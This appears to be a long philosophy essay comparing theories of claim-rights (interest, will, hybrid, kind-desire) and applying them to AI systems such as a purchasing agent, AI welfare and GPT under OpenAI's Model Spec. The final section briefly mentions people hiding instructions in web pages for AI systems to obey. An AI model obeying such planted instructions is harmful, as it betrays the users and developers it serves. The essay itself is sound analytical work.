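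But the repair may exclude too many people. McBride (2020), in *The Unavoidability of Evaluation for Interest Theories of Rights*, describes your brother's loss the same way as your grandmother's: his interests as a promisee suffer because your sister hasn't got her money. If your grandmother's loss is redundant, his seems redundant too, yet he is the one person who uncontroversially has a claim. Kurki (2021), in *The Interest Theory of Rights*, rejects all of McBride's criticisms. In a footnote he asks whether including waiver among the facts that prove a breach brings the interest theory closer to a hybrid, and answers that it doesn't become one, because the right-holder must still be someone whom the breach typically harms.

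Even if Kurki is right, it takes a lot of argument to show that the duty is owed to your brother and not to your grandmother. That result follows immediately from a theory that starts from waiver, because your brother can release you from the duty, while your grandmother and your sister's child can't.

### The Simple Hybrid

Starting from waiver is what the will theory does, and it goes wrong about people who can't waive anything. Sreenivasan's first proposal, the Simple Hybrid, adds a second way to qualify. X owes a duty to Y if and only if one of these is true:

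- Y has the power to waive the duty.
- Y does not have that power, and the reason is that Y is better off, on balance, without it.

Your brother qualifies because he can release you. A worker who can't sign away her right to safe conditions qualifies because the law withholds that power to protect her from an employer who might press her to give the right up. A comatose patient can't waive other people's duty not to assault him, but this doesn't harm his interests, so he keeps his claim too. Your sister's child doesn't qualify. The child can't release you from your promise because you made it to someone else, not because withholding that power protects the child. The same is ordinarily true of your sister, so Sreenivasan agrees with Hart on this point.

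Will theorists may reply that they don't need the extra condition. Simmonds argues that the worker still has some control, since she can sue her employer or decide not to, and that this is enough for a claim-right. Sreenivasan objects that, on the will theory, taking away one of her powers must still weaken her right. Pallikkathayil defends Simmonds by suggesting that a right's strength may depend on how important the duty is, not on how much control the holder has over it. That seems a fair answer for the worker, but it doesn't help the patient, who has no control, unless will theorists count a representative's control as his own. Pallikkathayil thinks they are entitled to.

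### From the simple version to the complex one

Sreenivasan then revises the Simple Hybrid in several ways and combines the results into what he calls the Complex Hybrid.

One revision allows for people who owe the same thing to two parties. A groom may owe it to both his fiancée and his mother to get to the church on time. If his mother releases him, he still has to be there because he owes it to his fiancée. Under this revision, his mother needs only the power to waive one of these duties to have a claim-right, even if the other remains.

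The Simple Hybrid also considers only waiver, while Hart's idea of full control includes enforcing a duty and forgiving compensation. Suppose the law let your sister sue you for the £100 but not release you from the promise. If lesser kinds of control count, she may have a claim-right in addition to your brother's.

The Simple Hybrid needs a separate revision to cover surrogates. A surgeon has a duty not to operate on a patient without consent, and it is often good for a comatose patient that a relative can consent on his behalf. Sreenivasan therefore adds that the patient keeps his claim if someone else has the power to waive the duty because this arrangement serves the patient's interests. In a footnote, he also considers the case in which the patient is best off if nobody has this power.

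On the Simple Hybrid, however, anyone who can waive a duty has the corresponding right, so the surgeon would owe the duty not to operate on the patient to the relative who can waive it. Parents would likewise hold rights that seem to be their children's. To prevent this, Sreenivasan requires that a right-holder's power to waive the duty be justified by its serving the holder's own interests. The relative has her power for the patient's sake, so she is not the right-holder.

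The Complex Hybrid combines these changes. It holds that X owes a duty to Y if and only if the amount of control that Y and any surrogate of Y's together have over the duty matches, by design, the amount that best advances Y's interests. Y's interests may be best advanced by full control, as when Y hires a painter, or by partial control, control by a trustee, or no control at all.

This complicates the original example. Your brother no longer has a claim merely because he can release you; he must have that power for his own good. Sreenivasan calls the complication mild, since he thinks any plausible theory of promising will imply that promisees have this power for their own benefit. If the correct theory doesn't, he is prepared to give up the assumption that promisees have claims. The requirement seems to give the theory a better result in some cases. If a donor promises a charity's treasurer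 £100 for the charity, the treasurer may be able to release the donor, but only for the charity's sake. It is natural to say that the donor owes the money to the charity.

### Prosecutors and painters

Two people with exactly the same powers can have different rights, because the reasons behind the distribution of control now matter. In Sreenivasan's example, the victim of an assault usually can't release the attacker from the criminal law's prohibition, because public prosecutors control its enforcement. Will theorists conclude that criminal law gives individuals no claim-rights, which interest theorists find absurd. Sreenivasan thinks neither side has given much of an argument.

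On the hybrid theory, whether attackers owe the duty to their victims depends on why prosecutors have this control. It may be that people are safer if they can't waive the prohibition, perhaps because violent partners would bully them into doing so. In that case attackers do owe the duty to their victims. But the reason may instead be that prosecutors apply the law more consistently than victims would, which benefits the administration of justice. Attackers then don't owe the duty to their victims. Sreenivasan sees nothing odd in the idea that a very weighty duty might be owed to no individual.

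Often both reasons apply, and then he asks which would outweigh the other if they conflicted. Suppose people would be safer if they could waive the prohibition themselves, but justice would be more consistent if prosecutors kept control. If legislators should still leave control with the prosecutors in that case, then consistency settles the matter even in the actual world, where the two reasons agree. Individuals would then have no claim-rights under the criminal law.

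This rule is less attractive when we apply it to the worker. Legislators may stop her from waiving safe conditions partly to protect her, and partly so that she can't undercut colleagues who refuse dangerous jobs. Suppose they would have imposed the restriction for her colleagues' sake even if it had been bad for her. Then, by Sreenivasan's rule, her employer doesn't owe her safe conditions, although she is the one who might lose a hand. This is a surprising result for a theory he designed to account for rights like hers, though he doesn't discuss this version of the case.

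A second example concerns an artist's right that others not distort or dismember his work. The French painter Bernard Buffet decorated six panels of a refrigerator, which was sold at a charity auction in Paris. He regarded the panels as one work and signed only one of them. Six months later, the buyer offered a single panel for sale at another auction. Buffet relied on this right in suing to stop the sale, and he won.

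That right protects Buffet's reputation and his ability to communicate through his work. It also protects the public's interests in seeing works as the artist made them and in preserving its artistic heritage. Together, these public interests may far outweigh Buffet's own. Raz faced a similar imbalance in the case of the journalist and let the public's interest add weight to the right-holder's. Sreenivasan objects that this uses the individual's status as a right-holder for other people's purposes. He thinks whether someone has a right should depend only on that person's own standing.

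The hybrid theory therefore separates the reasons for a duty from the reasons for giving someone control over it. The public's interests may explain why the duty not to cut up the refrigerator is so weighty. But the buyer owes that duty to Buffet if and only if Buffet has the amount of control over it that is best for Buffet, and has it for that reason.

But the public's interests can still prevent an artist from having a claim-right. Buffet should be allowed to waive the duty only if its purpose is compatible with the panels sometimes being separated, and only if he is a good judge of when it is. If letting artists permit the destruction of their work would harm the nation's heritage too much, the law should deny them that power. Since it would do so for the public's sake, Sreenivasan concludes that artists would then have no claim-right. In France, artists can't waive the duty but can choose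 whether to enforce it. Sreenivasan thinks this fits the spirit of his theory because it reflects concern for the artist's own interests.

### Does the theory find too many right-holders, or too few?

In 2012 Simon Căbulea May argued that the hybrid theory violates the same constraint that Sreenivasan uses against Raz. In the case of the artists, the objection might be that if the public needs works to stay intact, artists lose their claim-right even though nothing about the artists themselves has changed. Their status therefore depends on other people's interests.

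Sreenivasan can point out that on Raz's theory the public's interests can help to give someone a right, while on the hybrid theory they can only prevent someone from having one, because the artist's own interests must always support whatever control the artist has. This difference may not be enough, since an artist who has lost a right because of the public's interests might well think that the public has taken his standing too lightly. May thought that both theories could be revised to respect the constraint.

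Kramer and Steiner objected in 2007 that the hybrid theory has consequences that will theorists and interest theorists would both reject. To construct such a case, suppose the law requires companies to file accounts with a regulator. Legislators deliberately give junior bookkeepers no say over this duty, so that their bosses can't bully them into excusing a missed filing. Having no control is, by design, best for each bookkeeper. The Complex Hybrid then seems to imply that the company owes it to each bookkeeper to file its accounts. A will theorist will object that she has no control over the duty, and an interest theorist will object that the accounts are for investors.

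Sreenivasan has continued to defend the theory, including in *In defense of the hybrid theory* (2007), and his original article supplies a possible reply. Even if a say over the filing had been good for the bookkeepers, the legislators would presumably still have refused it, because investors need the accounts. So the investors' interests determine who has control, and the bookkeepers have no claim.

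This reply works, but it depends on the rule that threatened the worker's right to safe conditions. The theory needs that rule to avoid giving the bookkeepers a claim they shouldn't have, but the rule may also take away a claim the worker should have. A defender could perhaps distinguish the two cases, for example by saying that the safety rules exist to protect the worker's body. But that is a fact about what justifies the duty, and Sreenivasan says that a duty's justification doesn't determine to whom it is owed.

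### The purchasing agent's change of verdict

Sreenivasan's 2005 article doesn't discuss AI systems, so we have to infer from his conditions how the theory applies to them. Let's assume again that the purchasing agent itself holds the power to release suppliers from delivery dates.

On the Simple Hybrid, if the agent can waive the supplier's duty to deliver by Friday, then the supplier owes that duty to the agent. It makes no difference whether the agent has welfare or what the power is for. The resulting claim is also strangely narrow. Because the agent can postpone the delivery but can't cancel it, its claim covers only the timing of the delivery and not the brackets themselves.

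The Complex Hybrid reverses this. The firm allows its agent to move delivery dates so that parts arrive when the factory needs them and managers don't have to read every email. The power serves the firm, so the agent has no claim-right and is in the same position as the relative who makes decisions for a comatose patient. The firm has a claim to the brackets because its own control, and its agent's control on its behalf, are arranged for its benefit. This assumes that a firm has interests in the relevant sense, which most people who do business with firms will accept.

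A human buyer with the same power would also have no claim, and neither would an AI system with a rich inner life, so the agent's lack of a claim isn't due to its being a machine. Being unusually good at its job wouldn't give it a claim either. Sreenivasan says that the Complex Hybrid gives no claim-right to someone who has control over a duty because she is a superb judge of what is best for society, since the control isn't for her sake. Many of the powers that people give to AI systems are likely to be of this kind, because people will give them to whichever systems make the best decisions.

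The firm might be able to make its agent a right-holder by changing the purpose of the power. Suppose the system has welfare, rush orders distress it, and the firm lets it postpone deliveries to spare it the distress. Its control then seems to serve its own interests by design. But it would be odd if the supplier therefore owed the system punctual deliveries, just as it would be odd if a stressed human buyer gained such a claim because a kind manager let her move dates on bad days. Sreenivasan's rule for mixed reasons usually avoids this result, because the firm's interests determine who has control if the manager would withdraw the permission as soon as late parts became expensive. But the theory has to accept the odd claim if the manager would keep the permission even at great cost to the firm.

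### If the system can suffer

Orders for brackets are a poor test of what people might owe an AI system, because nobody thinks the brackets are for its benefit. Suppose instead that some AI systems have welfare, and that a law forbids firms that test them from causing them severe distress. Do the firms owe this duty to the systems?

A system that can't understand what a waiver is can't exercise any control over a duty. The Simple Hybrid still appears to preserve its claim, because Sreenivasan says that someone who is incompetent to waive a duty trivially satisfies the second condition. There is no need to stop such a being from using a power to its own disadvantage, since it can't use one at all.

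This treatment suits the comatose patient, but it can't be right as it stands. Suppose your sister's child is a newborn. She can't release you from your promise and couldn't use the power if she had it. If that were enough for the duty to be owed to her, you would owe her the £100, and the hybrid theory would have the same implication that Sreenivasan objects to in the interest theory. A natural repair is to ask whether the being would have control over the duty if it became competent. The comatose patient would regain the power to permit or forbid what people do to his body. The newborn would gain the same power over her body as she grew up, but she would never gain power over your promise to your brother.

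With that repair, a system that can't control anything still has a claim if a competent system of the same sort would control whether firms may cause it distress. So we can't settle the first case without knowing how the law would treat a more capable system.

Suppose the system can understand a waiver and decide whether to give one, but the law doesn't let it. The legislators might worry that developers would train their systems to consent to anything. If they withhold the power of waiver for the systems' own protection, the testing firms owe the duty to the systems, just as employers owe safe conditions to workers who can't waive them. But the legislators might instead want to stop laboratories with compliant systems from gaining an advantage over more careful competitors, or they might think it dangerous for AI systems to have anything to bargain with. If reasons like these are decisive,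 the system has no claim under that law.

In both versions the law contains the same words, the firms must do the same things, and the system suffers just as much if they don't. Only the reason for denying the system control differs. Sreenivasan accepts this sort of result in criminal law, so he would have little reason to reject it here. An interest theorist using Kramer's version would say that the firms owe the duty to the system either way, provided it is the kind of being that can have rights, because proving a breach requires proving that a firm caused the system distress.

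A developer's control can also defeat the system's claim. Suppose the law lets the developer waive the prohibition whenever a stressful test would help it sell a better product. On the Complex Hybrid, a surrogate's control has to match what is best for the party it represents, and the developer's control doesn't. The testing firm then owes the duty to the developer, if to anyone. Suppose instead that the law gave the power to waive it to an independent guardian, who could permit a distressing test only for the system's own good, for example to find and repair a fault that would cause it worse distress later. The system would then have a claim-right, even though it never made a decision about the duty itself.

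A separate duty might survive the developer's waiver. If I tell a dog-walker that I don't mind whether he kicks my dog, I release him from any duty he owed me not to kick it, but most people would say he still has a duty not to. Sreenivasan allows someone to owe the same thing to two parties, as the groom does. So the developer's waiver removes the testing firm's duty to the developer, but the firm might still have another duty, with the same content, that the developer can't waive. The hybrid theory doesn't determine whether it does.

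### Who designs a moral right?

Laws have makers, so we can in principle find out what a distribution of control is for. This is harder with moral rights, because "by design" seems to require a designer, and nobody passed a statute giving you control over whether other people may touch you. Sreenivasan's article deliberately ignores the difference between legal and moral rights to concentrate on what they have in common.

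He explains that he includes the phrase to keep the theory sensitive to the justification for a party's position. May also presents the theory, as applied to moral duties, as a claim about whose interests justify giving someone control. On this reading, the morally relevant question is why someone should have control, rather than why they actually have it.

This makes a large difference to AI systems. A slaveholder in the American South could legally permit other people to do things to an enslaved man that they otherwise had no right to do. Because the slaveholder had this power for his own benefit, on the hybrid theory the legal duty not to do these things without permission was not owed to the enslaved man. But the law had no authority to give away the man's moral control over what others did to him. He kept his moral claim because, morally, he was still the one who should have had that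 control, for his own sake.

By the same reasoning, a developer can't remove an AI system's moral claims by writing itself a power of waiver. If the system has welfare and could make its own decisions, we have to ask whether the developer should have that power. If the developer should have it only as a trustee for the system, the system has a moral claim, and the developer abuses the power by using it selfishly. So the verdicts about the testing firms hold for legal rights, but they apply to moral rights only when the legal arrangement is justified.

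Letting AI systems decide which protections to waive might sometimes be so dangerous that people are morally justified in denying them this control for everyone else's safety. In that case, the Complex Hybrid implies that people still have a duty not to torment a system, but they don't owe that duty to the system. Someone who tormented it would violate the duty without depriving the system of anything it was owed.

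That is hard to accept about people as well as AI systems. Many people think that a man's consent does not make it permissible to torture him. Suppose the best explanation is that a society which allowed consensual torture would become crueller to everyone. Then it is for other people's sake that he lacks the power to waive the duty, and the theory implies that his torturer owed him nothing. It seems much more likely that the theory is wrong here than that the torturer has not wronged him. If so, we should also hesitate to conclude that an AI system loses its claim because other people have good reasons to deny it control.

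McBride's *The Tracking Theory of Claim-Rights* (2023) develops a different hybrid theory, which doesn't refer to design or to anyone's purposes. It draws on Sreenivasan and on Robert Nozick's view that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would vary with the facts in the right way. On McBride's theory, whether a party holds a right depends on how its control over a duty is related, across possible situations, to its interest in having that control. Roughly, the test is whether an AI system would have control if having control were good for it, and would lack control if it weren't. If a developer had the power to waive the duty for the developer's own benefit, the system would still fail this test, because the developer would keep that power whatever was good for the system.

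Both hybrid theories also assume that somebody has a duty. Every version of Sreenivasan's formula begins by supposing that X is duty-bound to do something, and he says that he takes the justification of the duty as given. In the earlier example, the terms of use forbid users to abuse an AI model. The company can waive that duty, for instance by hiring testers to insult the model and see how it reacts. If the company has that power for its own benefit, users owe the duty to the company and not to the model. The hybrid theory leaves open whether users also have a moral duty not to abuse the model. Someone who thinks they have no such duty, because the model has no welfare or because its welfare doesn't count, can accept the whole theory without changing her mind.

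## What does the kind-desire theory mean by wanting something as a member of a kind?

In *The Nature of Claim-Rights* (2013), Wenar explained to whom people owe their duties, a question he had left open in 2005. On his kind-desire theory, we find the holder of a claim-right by considering what people want as journalists, parents, promisees or human beings. A journalist can therefore have a right that the police not make her name her sources, even if she would happily name them.

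Wenar developed the kind-desire theory from a remark by Raz, who noticed that people's rights often don't match their interests. Raz suggested that people might hold some rights because of general characteristics, such as being the beneficiary of a promise or the national of a certain state. The explanation below relies mainly on Schaab's *Why it is Disrespectful to Violate Rights* (2017), which sets out the theory in detail and reproduces Wenar's definition.

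### The three conditions

Wenar's definition applies to any system of norms that refers to parties by their kinds, as employment law refers to employers and employees. A member of one kind has a claim-right against a member of another if and only if three conditions hold:

- The norms give members of the other kind, as such, a duty to act in some way towards members of the first kind, as such.
- Members of the first kind, as such, want that duty fulfilled.
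- Enforcing the duty is appropriate, other things being equal.

An employee's right to her wages meets all three. The law gives employers a duty to pay employees, employees as such want to be paid, and a court may make an employer pay.

The first condition doesn't assume that employers owe the duty to employees, which would make the definition circular. It requires only that the duty be to do something to or for an employee, and people can have a duty to do something to a person without owing it to that person. For example, "shoot" is one of the verbs in Wenar's definition, and a firing squad has a duty to shoot the condemned prisoner. But condemned prisoners have no reason, as condemned prisoners, to want to be shot, so the prisoner has no right to it. The second condition also gives the right answer about John, the citizen in Kramer's example who has to report his parents for grumbling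 about the government. Parents as such don't want their children to inform on them, so John's parents have no right to be reported.

The third condition excludes some duties that people want others to fulfil. If you drive your neighbour to hospital at three in the morning, he ought to be grateful, and people who do favours may well have reason to want gratitude. But as Schaab observes, we don't ordinarily say that they have a right to it, apparently because enforcing such a duty would be inappropriate. Wenar is sympathetic to this view.

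Prison wardens fail the first condition. Prisoners have a legal duty to stay in prison. Wardens, as wardens, surely want them to stay, and the state may use force to keep them there. But the description of the duty doesn't mention wardens, so they have no right that prisoners fulfil it.

This is the right answer, but it seems to depend too much on how legislators word the rule. Suppose they replaced it with a rule that prisoners must not leave their warden's custody. Prisoners would have to do the same things as before, but all three conditions would now seem to hold, and wardens would have gained a right. A defender of the theory could say that the new rule mentions wardens only to say where prisoners must stay. That is plausible, but we would then need a way to tell when a rule mentions a party merely for convenience and when it concerns how people treat that party. It would be hard to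 do this without relying on our sense of who is owed what.

### Wanting without a desire

In Wenar's sense, members of a kind want something when each of them has a reason to want it simply because they belong to the kind. This differs from the usual sense of wanting, which is a state of mind. *Rights and Virtues* (Micka 2018) gives the example of a bartender called John. Bartenders have a duty to serve customers, so John, as a bartender, wants to serve them, though he may personally have no wish to.

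People often talk this way. A goalkeeper who has secretly bet on the other team hopes to let in a goal, but someone explaining football to a child can still point at him and say that he wants to keep the ball out. Wenar thinks we depend on such statements to make sense of social situations. A customer who catches John's eye is relying on what bartenders want and needn't know anything about John.

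Rights don't come and go with a person's desires, as they would if "want" referred to a mental state. A woman who has forgotten lending her brother £50 has no desire to get it back, but he still owes it to her. As a lender, she has a reason to want it back whether or not she remembers the loan.

Wenar defines a kind broadly, as "a set of entities that share defining characteristics". Most kinds in this sense give their members no reason to want anything. People born on a Tuesday are a kind, for example, but they have no reason to want anything as people born on a Tuesday. Wenar lists three classes of kind that do give their members reasons to want things.

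### Roles that carry duties

Some roles consist largely of duties, and anyone in such a role has a reason to want to perform them. Micka adds that wanting to perform a duty implies wanting the rights that make performing it possible. Wenar calls these "enabling rights", a term he takes from John Rawls.

A parent's right to medical information is an example. In most countries, doctors have a duty to tell parents about their child's treatment. Parents have a duty to look after their child, which they can hardly do without knowing what is wrong, so as parents they want doctors to tell them. A frightened father may not want to hear about his daughter's scan, but he still has the right to be told, and we don't need to show that knowing would be good for him.

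Wenar says that people historically linked the right to free speech to a duty as well. Citizens had a duty to take part in public discussion, so as citizens they wanted to be able to speak. He even suggests that people originally ascribed all rights on the basis of roles that carried duties.

The journalist's right to protect her sources works much the same way. Suppose a nurse tells a reporter that a hospital is hiding deaths, and the law forbids the police from making journalists name their sources. The police then have a duty concerning journalists as such. Journalists, as journalists, have reason to want the police to fulfil it, because they promise confidentiality to people who otherwise wouldn't talk. Courts may appropriately stop an officer who ignores the rule. So the reporter has a claim-right, even if she dislikes the nurse and a publisher has offered her a large sum for the full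 story.

Raz traced this protection to the public's interest, and Cruft (2021) suggests that other press rights, such as the right to launch "sting" operations, appear to have the same kind of basis. Wenar can agree that legislators protect journalists for the public's sake. On his theory, that purpose explains why the police have the duty, but the reporter has the right because of what journalists want.

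### Roles whose norms ascribe wants

Promisees have no special duties that would explain their rights. If you promise to help me move house, I needn't do anything. Wenar says that in such cases the norms of the role ascribe a want to whoever occupies it. Anyone who understands what a promisee is knows that promisees, as such, want people to keep the promises made to them.

Ownership is another role of this sort. Suppose a man inherits an ugly vase and secretly hopes somebody will steal it. As its owner, he wants other people to leave it alone, because the norms of property ascribe that desire to all owners. A burglar who takes the vase therefore violates the man's right, even though the theft benefits the man.

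The man could instead give the vase away and would then no longer be its owner. Wenar points out that people can enter and leave some kinds by choice. This lets the theory account for the control that will theorists emphasize. A promisee who releases the promisor stops being the promisee of that promise, so she no longer has a role-based reason to want him to keep it.

### Natural kinds

Micka explains that Wenar first stated his theory for social roles and then replaced "role" with "kind" to include human beings and animals, which aren't roles. The conditions stayed the same, but members of a natural kind want, as such, whatever is in their interests as members of that kind. Dogs as such want people not to kick them. A norm that forbids people to kick dogs therefore gives dogs a claim-right, provided that enforcing it is appropriate.

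This part of the theory solves two of the will theory's problems. A comatose patient can't choose anything, but he is still a human being, so he still has a reason to want people not to assault him. The theory also explains how the right against enslavement can survive its holder's consent. A person can't resign from being human as a reporter can resign from a job, so if human beings as such have reason to want not to be enslaved, someone who agrees to be a slave still has that reason.

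It also brings Wenar close to the interest theory. Schaab reports that Wenar acknowledges a partial overlap with interest theorists who hold an objective-list view of well-being. On such a view, things like knowledge and meaningful relationships make a life go well in addition to pleasure, whether or not the person cares about them.

People disagree about what members of some natural kinds want. Most of us are confident that children as such want food and protection, but much less sure whether they want to be free to marry or to choose their own religion. Wenar accepts this, and predicts that people will be as confident about a human right as they are about the corresponding want. Micka compares the theory to a clock whose numbers we can't read. We understand how it tells the time, but we can't tell what time it is without knowing what the numbers mean. Similarly, to find out which rights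 children have, we need either an existing legal or social code or a moral theory of our own.

### Why Wenar stopped looking for functions

The several-functions theory did not settle whether the supplier owed the brackets to the firm or to its purchasing agent. The kind-desire theory is an attempt to fill this gap without relying on any function. In 2013, Wenar aimed to account for all the statements about claim-rights that make sense to competent speakers, including false ones, and no others. He sought to explain when people ascribe rights, and explicitly left open what justifies those rights.

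Suppose a gang's code requires shopkeepers to pay its collectors every Friday. Collectors, as collectors, want the shopkeepers to pay, and it is appropriate under the code to make them pay. So a collector has a claim-right to the money within the code. We can say this without thinking that the shopkeepers ought to pay, just as we can say that a rule of chess permits a move we think is stupid. A theory of what rights do for people, or of why they matter, would have to include more about the collector.

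The kind-desire theory covers only claim-rights, so we still need the several-functions theory, or something like it, to explain which privileges, powers and immunities are rights. Micka uses both theories, but also suggests that the kind-desire theory explains a judge's right to sentence criminals, since a judge needs that right to do her job. This stretches the theory too far, because the right to sentence is a power, and Wenar's definition begins with a duty that somebody else has. The definition does explain claims that protect the judge's use of her power. For example, if court officers have a duty to obey judges, then judges, as judges, want them to fulfil it.

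### Is a kind-based want just an interest?

Kramer published doubts about the alternatives to the interest theory in 2013. His *In defence of the interest theory of right-holding* (2017) replies to Wenar's objections to Kramer's theory. It appeared in *New Essays on the Nature of Rights*, edited by McBride. In the same volume, Simon Căbulea May defended the interest theory by comparing it with the kind-desire theory, and James Penner discussed whether judges hold the powers of their office as rights, a question Wenar and Kramer dispute.

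An interest theorist would naturally object that Wenar has given interests a new name, which fits Frydrych's charge against all the alternative theories. If promisees have reason to want promises kept because kept promises are usually good for promisees, Wenar's second condition is hard to distinguish from Kramer's test of what is typically beneficial.

For natural kinds, this is largely correct, as Wenar more or less admits. It is less convincing for roles, because people can have a reason to want something that isn't typically good for them. Suppose the police have a duty to let bomb-disposal officers through a cordon. Walking towards a bomb is typically very bad for people, including bomb-disposal officers. But as bomb-disposal officers they want the police to let them through, so on Wenar's theory they have a right to it. Kramer could answer that it is good for such an officer to be able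 to do her job. He would then need a reason to think this benefit typically outweighs the danger of being blown up, which seems doubtful for the most dangerous jobs.

One of Kramer's examples raises a similar difficulty. Damian, a masochist, has made a contract with Gregory that requires Gregory to torture him in a particular way. Kramer says that if the law treats the contract as binding, Damian has a claim-right to be tortured. Torture is bad for almost everyone, but sane people typically benefit from getting what they intensely desire.

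Suppose that Damian's desire disappears on Tuesday, before he has released Gregory from the contract. The torture no longer benefits someone like Damian, so on Kramer's theory his claim-right seems to disappear too. Wenar's theory gives a better answer: Damian still has the right because he is still a party to the contract, although he would be wise to give it up. Kramer might reply that the contract protects something more general, such as Damian's ability to rely on agreements, which is typically good for people who make them. But to say this, he has to compare Damian with other parties to contracts and ignore what is peculiar to him. If the two theories then agree, it may be because Kramer has moved towards Wenar, not because Wenar was an interest theorist all along.

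### Wants that come from the right

Rowan Cruft raises a more serious objection in *Rights' Elusive Relation to Interests*, a chapter of his 2019 book. He argues that law and promising let us create rights wherever we wish, whatever the right-holder's interests or desires. Neither the kind-desire theory nor the interest theories of Raz and Kramer allow for this.

Suppose a town council adopts a rule that the parks department must plant a tulip for every resident born on a Tuesday, and declares that each of these residents has a right to a tulip. The rule is silly, but the council seems to have created the right. Being born on a Tuesday gives a person no reason to want anything, so the kind-desire theory seems to imply that the council has not created the right.

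Wenar could say that once the rule exists, Tuesday's children do have a reason to want their tulips, because they are entitled to them. Cruft calls this a "status desire". Everyone who has a right has a status desire that others fulfil it, simply as the holder of that right. But the desire is circular. Tuesday's children want the tulips, in this sense, only because they have a right to them, so the desire can't explain the right. Cruft thinks these circular desires make it easy to overlook the theory's limitations. He still grants that Wenar's theory, like Kramer's, comes very close to stating a necessary condition for having a right.

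The objection affects some of Wenar's three classes more than others. We can know that a parent has a duty to care for her child, and infer that she wants medical information, before we know whether she has a right to it. Likewise, we can know that kicking is bad for dogs before we know whether dogs have rights. It is less clear how we know what promisees and owners want. Perhaps we learn what promisees want from the place promises have in people's lives, since people make promises so that others can count on them. If so, the want comes before the right and can help to explain it. But if the norm that ascribes the want is just the norm that gives promisees their right, the theory adds little to the claim that they have the right. The theory is therefore most informative about parents and dogs, and least informative about recently invented roles.

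Cruft also objected in 2013 that violating a right based only on the norms of a role might not disrespect the individual who holds it.

### Can doing a job give someone an interest?

Interest theorists can also try to explain role-based rights without Wenar's theory. *Rights, Roles, and Interests* (Mullins 2019) defends Raz's version of the interest theory by arguing that performing a worthwhile role is itself in a person's interests.

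Mullins starts from the claim that duties are part of what a role is. It would be very strange to call someone chancellor of the exchequer but deny that he has any duty to prepare a budget. Mullins then argues that our roles shape our lives as our other projects and attachments do, and that performing a worthwhile role is good for us. Someone who becomes a dogcatcher gains an interest in catching dogs, even if the work is often unpleasant. Since the duties are part of the role, they serve her interests too. If her interest in performing the role is enough to justify other people's duties towards her, she has rights as a dogcatcher.

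This suggests an answer to Kamm's objection that the journalist's interest isn't sufficient if it needs support from the public's interests. The public needs journalists, which makes journalism worthwhile, and because it is worthwhile, doing it well is good for the journalist. Mullins takes "sufficient" to mean that if the interest exists, there is reason enough for the duty. The journalist wouldn't have the interest if nobody needed news, but given that she has it, we don't need to count the public's interests again.

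Mullins also allows one interest to justify a set of duties. A parent's interest in raising a child may justify duties to provide child support, to offer schooling and not to interfere with the child's religious upbringing. A parent could manage without any one of these duties, but together they are enough to protect the parent's role.

Mullins acknowledges that the argument fails if only pleasure or the satisfaction of desires can make a life better, because a role's value to other people would then make no difference to how good the role is for the person who performs it. Many philosophers reject that view of well-being, so this isn't a major problem for the argument.

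A larger problem is that an interest in doing worthwhile work may be too weak to support the right to conceal a source. A student might fill in at a newspaper for one day, take a call from a whistleblower and never work as a journalist again. The job hardly shapes her life. Yet if the law protects everyone who works as a journalist, she has the same right as a reporter who has worked there for thirty years. Wenar can explain this easily, because the student was as much a journalist that day as anyone else in the newsroom.

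Mullins's partial answer is that we can ascribe rights in a "noncommitted" way. In law and other systems of rules, people may ascribe a right to a role-holder because others believe that the role sufficiently promotes its holder's interests, whether or not it actually does. So a lawyer can say that the student has a right without believing that her day at the newspaper did her any good. But this makes the explanation more like Wenar's, because it now depends on what people assume about journalists in general and no longer on the student's own interests.

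Mullins's explanation works better for parents. Suppose a hospital refuses to tell a mother that her daughter has leukaemia. It has kept her from doing something central to her life, and this seems to be part of why she has a right to know. On Wenar's theory, her right has the same basis as that of a guardian whom a court appointed that morning, if the law gives guardians the same duties as parents and doctors the same duty to inform them. That may be all a lawyer needs to know about the two cases. But her interest in being a parent to her daughter seems much more relevant than the norms that define the role if we are asking whether she would have a moral right to the information even without a legal one.

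Both explanations can be true of the same right, because Mullins tries to justify role-based rights and Wenar tries to say when people ascribe them. They differ over holders who don't benefit from the role. A role can give someone a right in the way Mullins describes only if performing it is good for them, so an AI system without welfare could not gain a right from its job in that way, but Wenar's conditions don't mention welfare.

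## Does the role of assistant, employee or agent give an AI system rights?

On the kind-desire theory, an AI system without welfare could get a claim-right from its job if the rules defining the job meet Wenar's three conditions: a duty towards holders of the job, a reason for them to want it fulfilled, and appropriate enforcement. People often call the same piece of software an assistant, an employee and an agent, but these words belong to different systems of norms. Wenar's definition requires one system to support all three conditions, so we can't combine a duty from employment law with a want from a software company's manual. The verdicts on the three roles are inferences from that definition.

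### Assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. The April 2025 edition described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025). A revised edition, published in October 2026, calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", as Constantin notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

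The system of norms here is OpenAI's policy, the Model Spec. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work. The Spec mainly covers what GPT should do for other people, such as being truthful and warning users who are about to make a mistake, but not overruling them. For GPT to have a claim-right, someone would need to owe a duty to GPT.

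GPT's duties can still help it to get a claim-right, because Wenar thinks that people with duties want whatever makes it possible to perform them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that GPT should flag any evidence that a model has the wrong goals or that somebody has compromised human oversight. It can't do this effectively if nobody reads its reports. If OpenAI required its safety staff to read every such report within a day, the staff would have a duty towards GPT as such, GPT would have a reason to want them to fulfil it, and a manager could properly discipline anyone who left the reports unread. GPT would then have a claim-right that the staff read its reports, on the same basis as a parent's right to hear about a child's scan.

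A rule against tampering could have the same effect. Some people hide instructions in web pages for AI systems to read and obey, and Mowshowitz lists manipulation by third parties among the risks that the new Spec covers. If OpenAI forbade developers to hide instructions for GPT in this way, GPT would have a reason to want them to comply, because it has a duty to follow its legitimate instructions.

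OpenAI also puts itself under obligations. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the Spec includes public commitments about how it intends to train models and the limits on how it deploys them. Suppose OpenAI promised the public never to train GPT to lie to users. The public would have a right to this, and GPT, which has a duty to be honest, would seem to have one too. It sounds odd to say that OpenAI would break a duty to GPT by training it to lie, but the oddness seems to come from our doubts about GPT rather than from the way Wenar's conditions work. If a newspaper owner promised readers never to order reporters to lie, we could easily believe that the reporters had a right to this as well.

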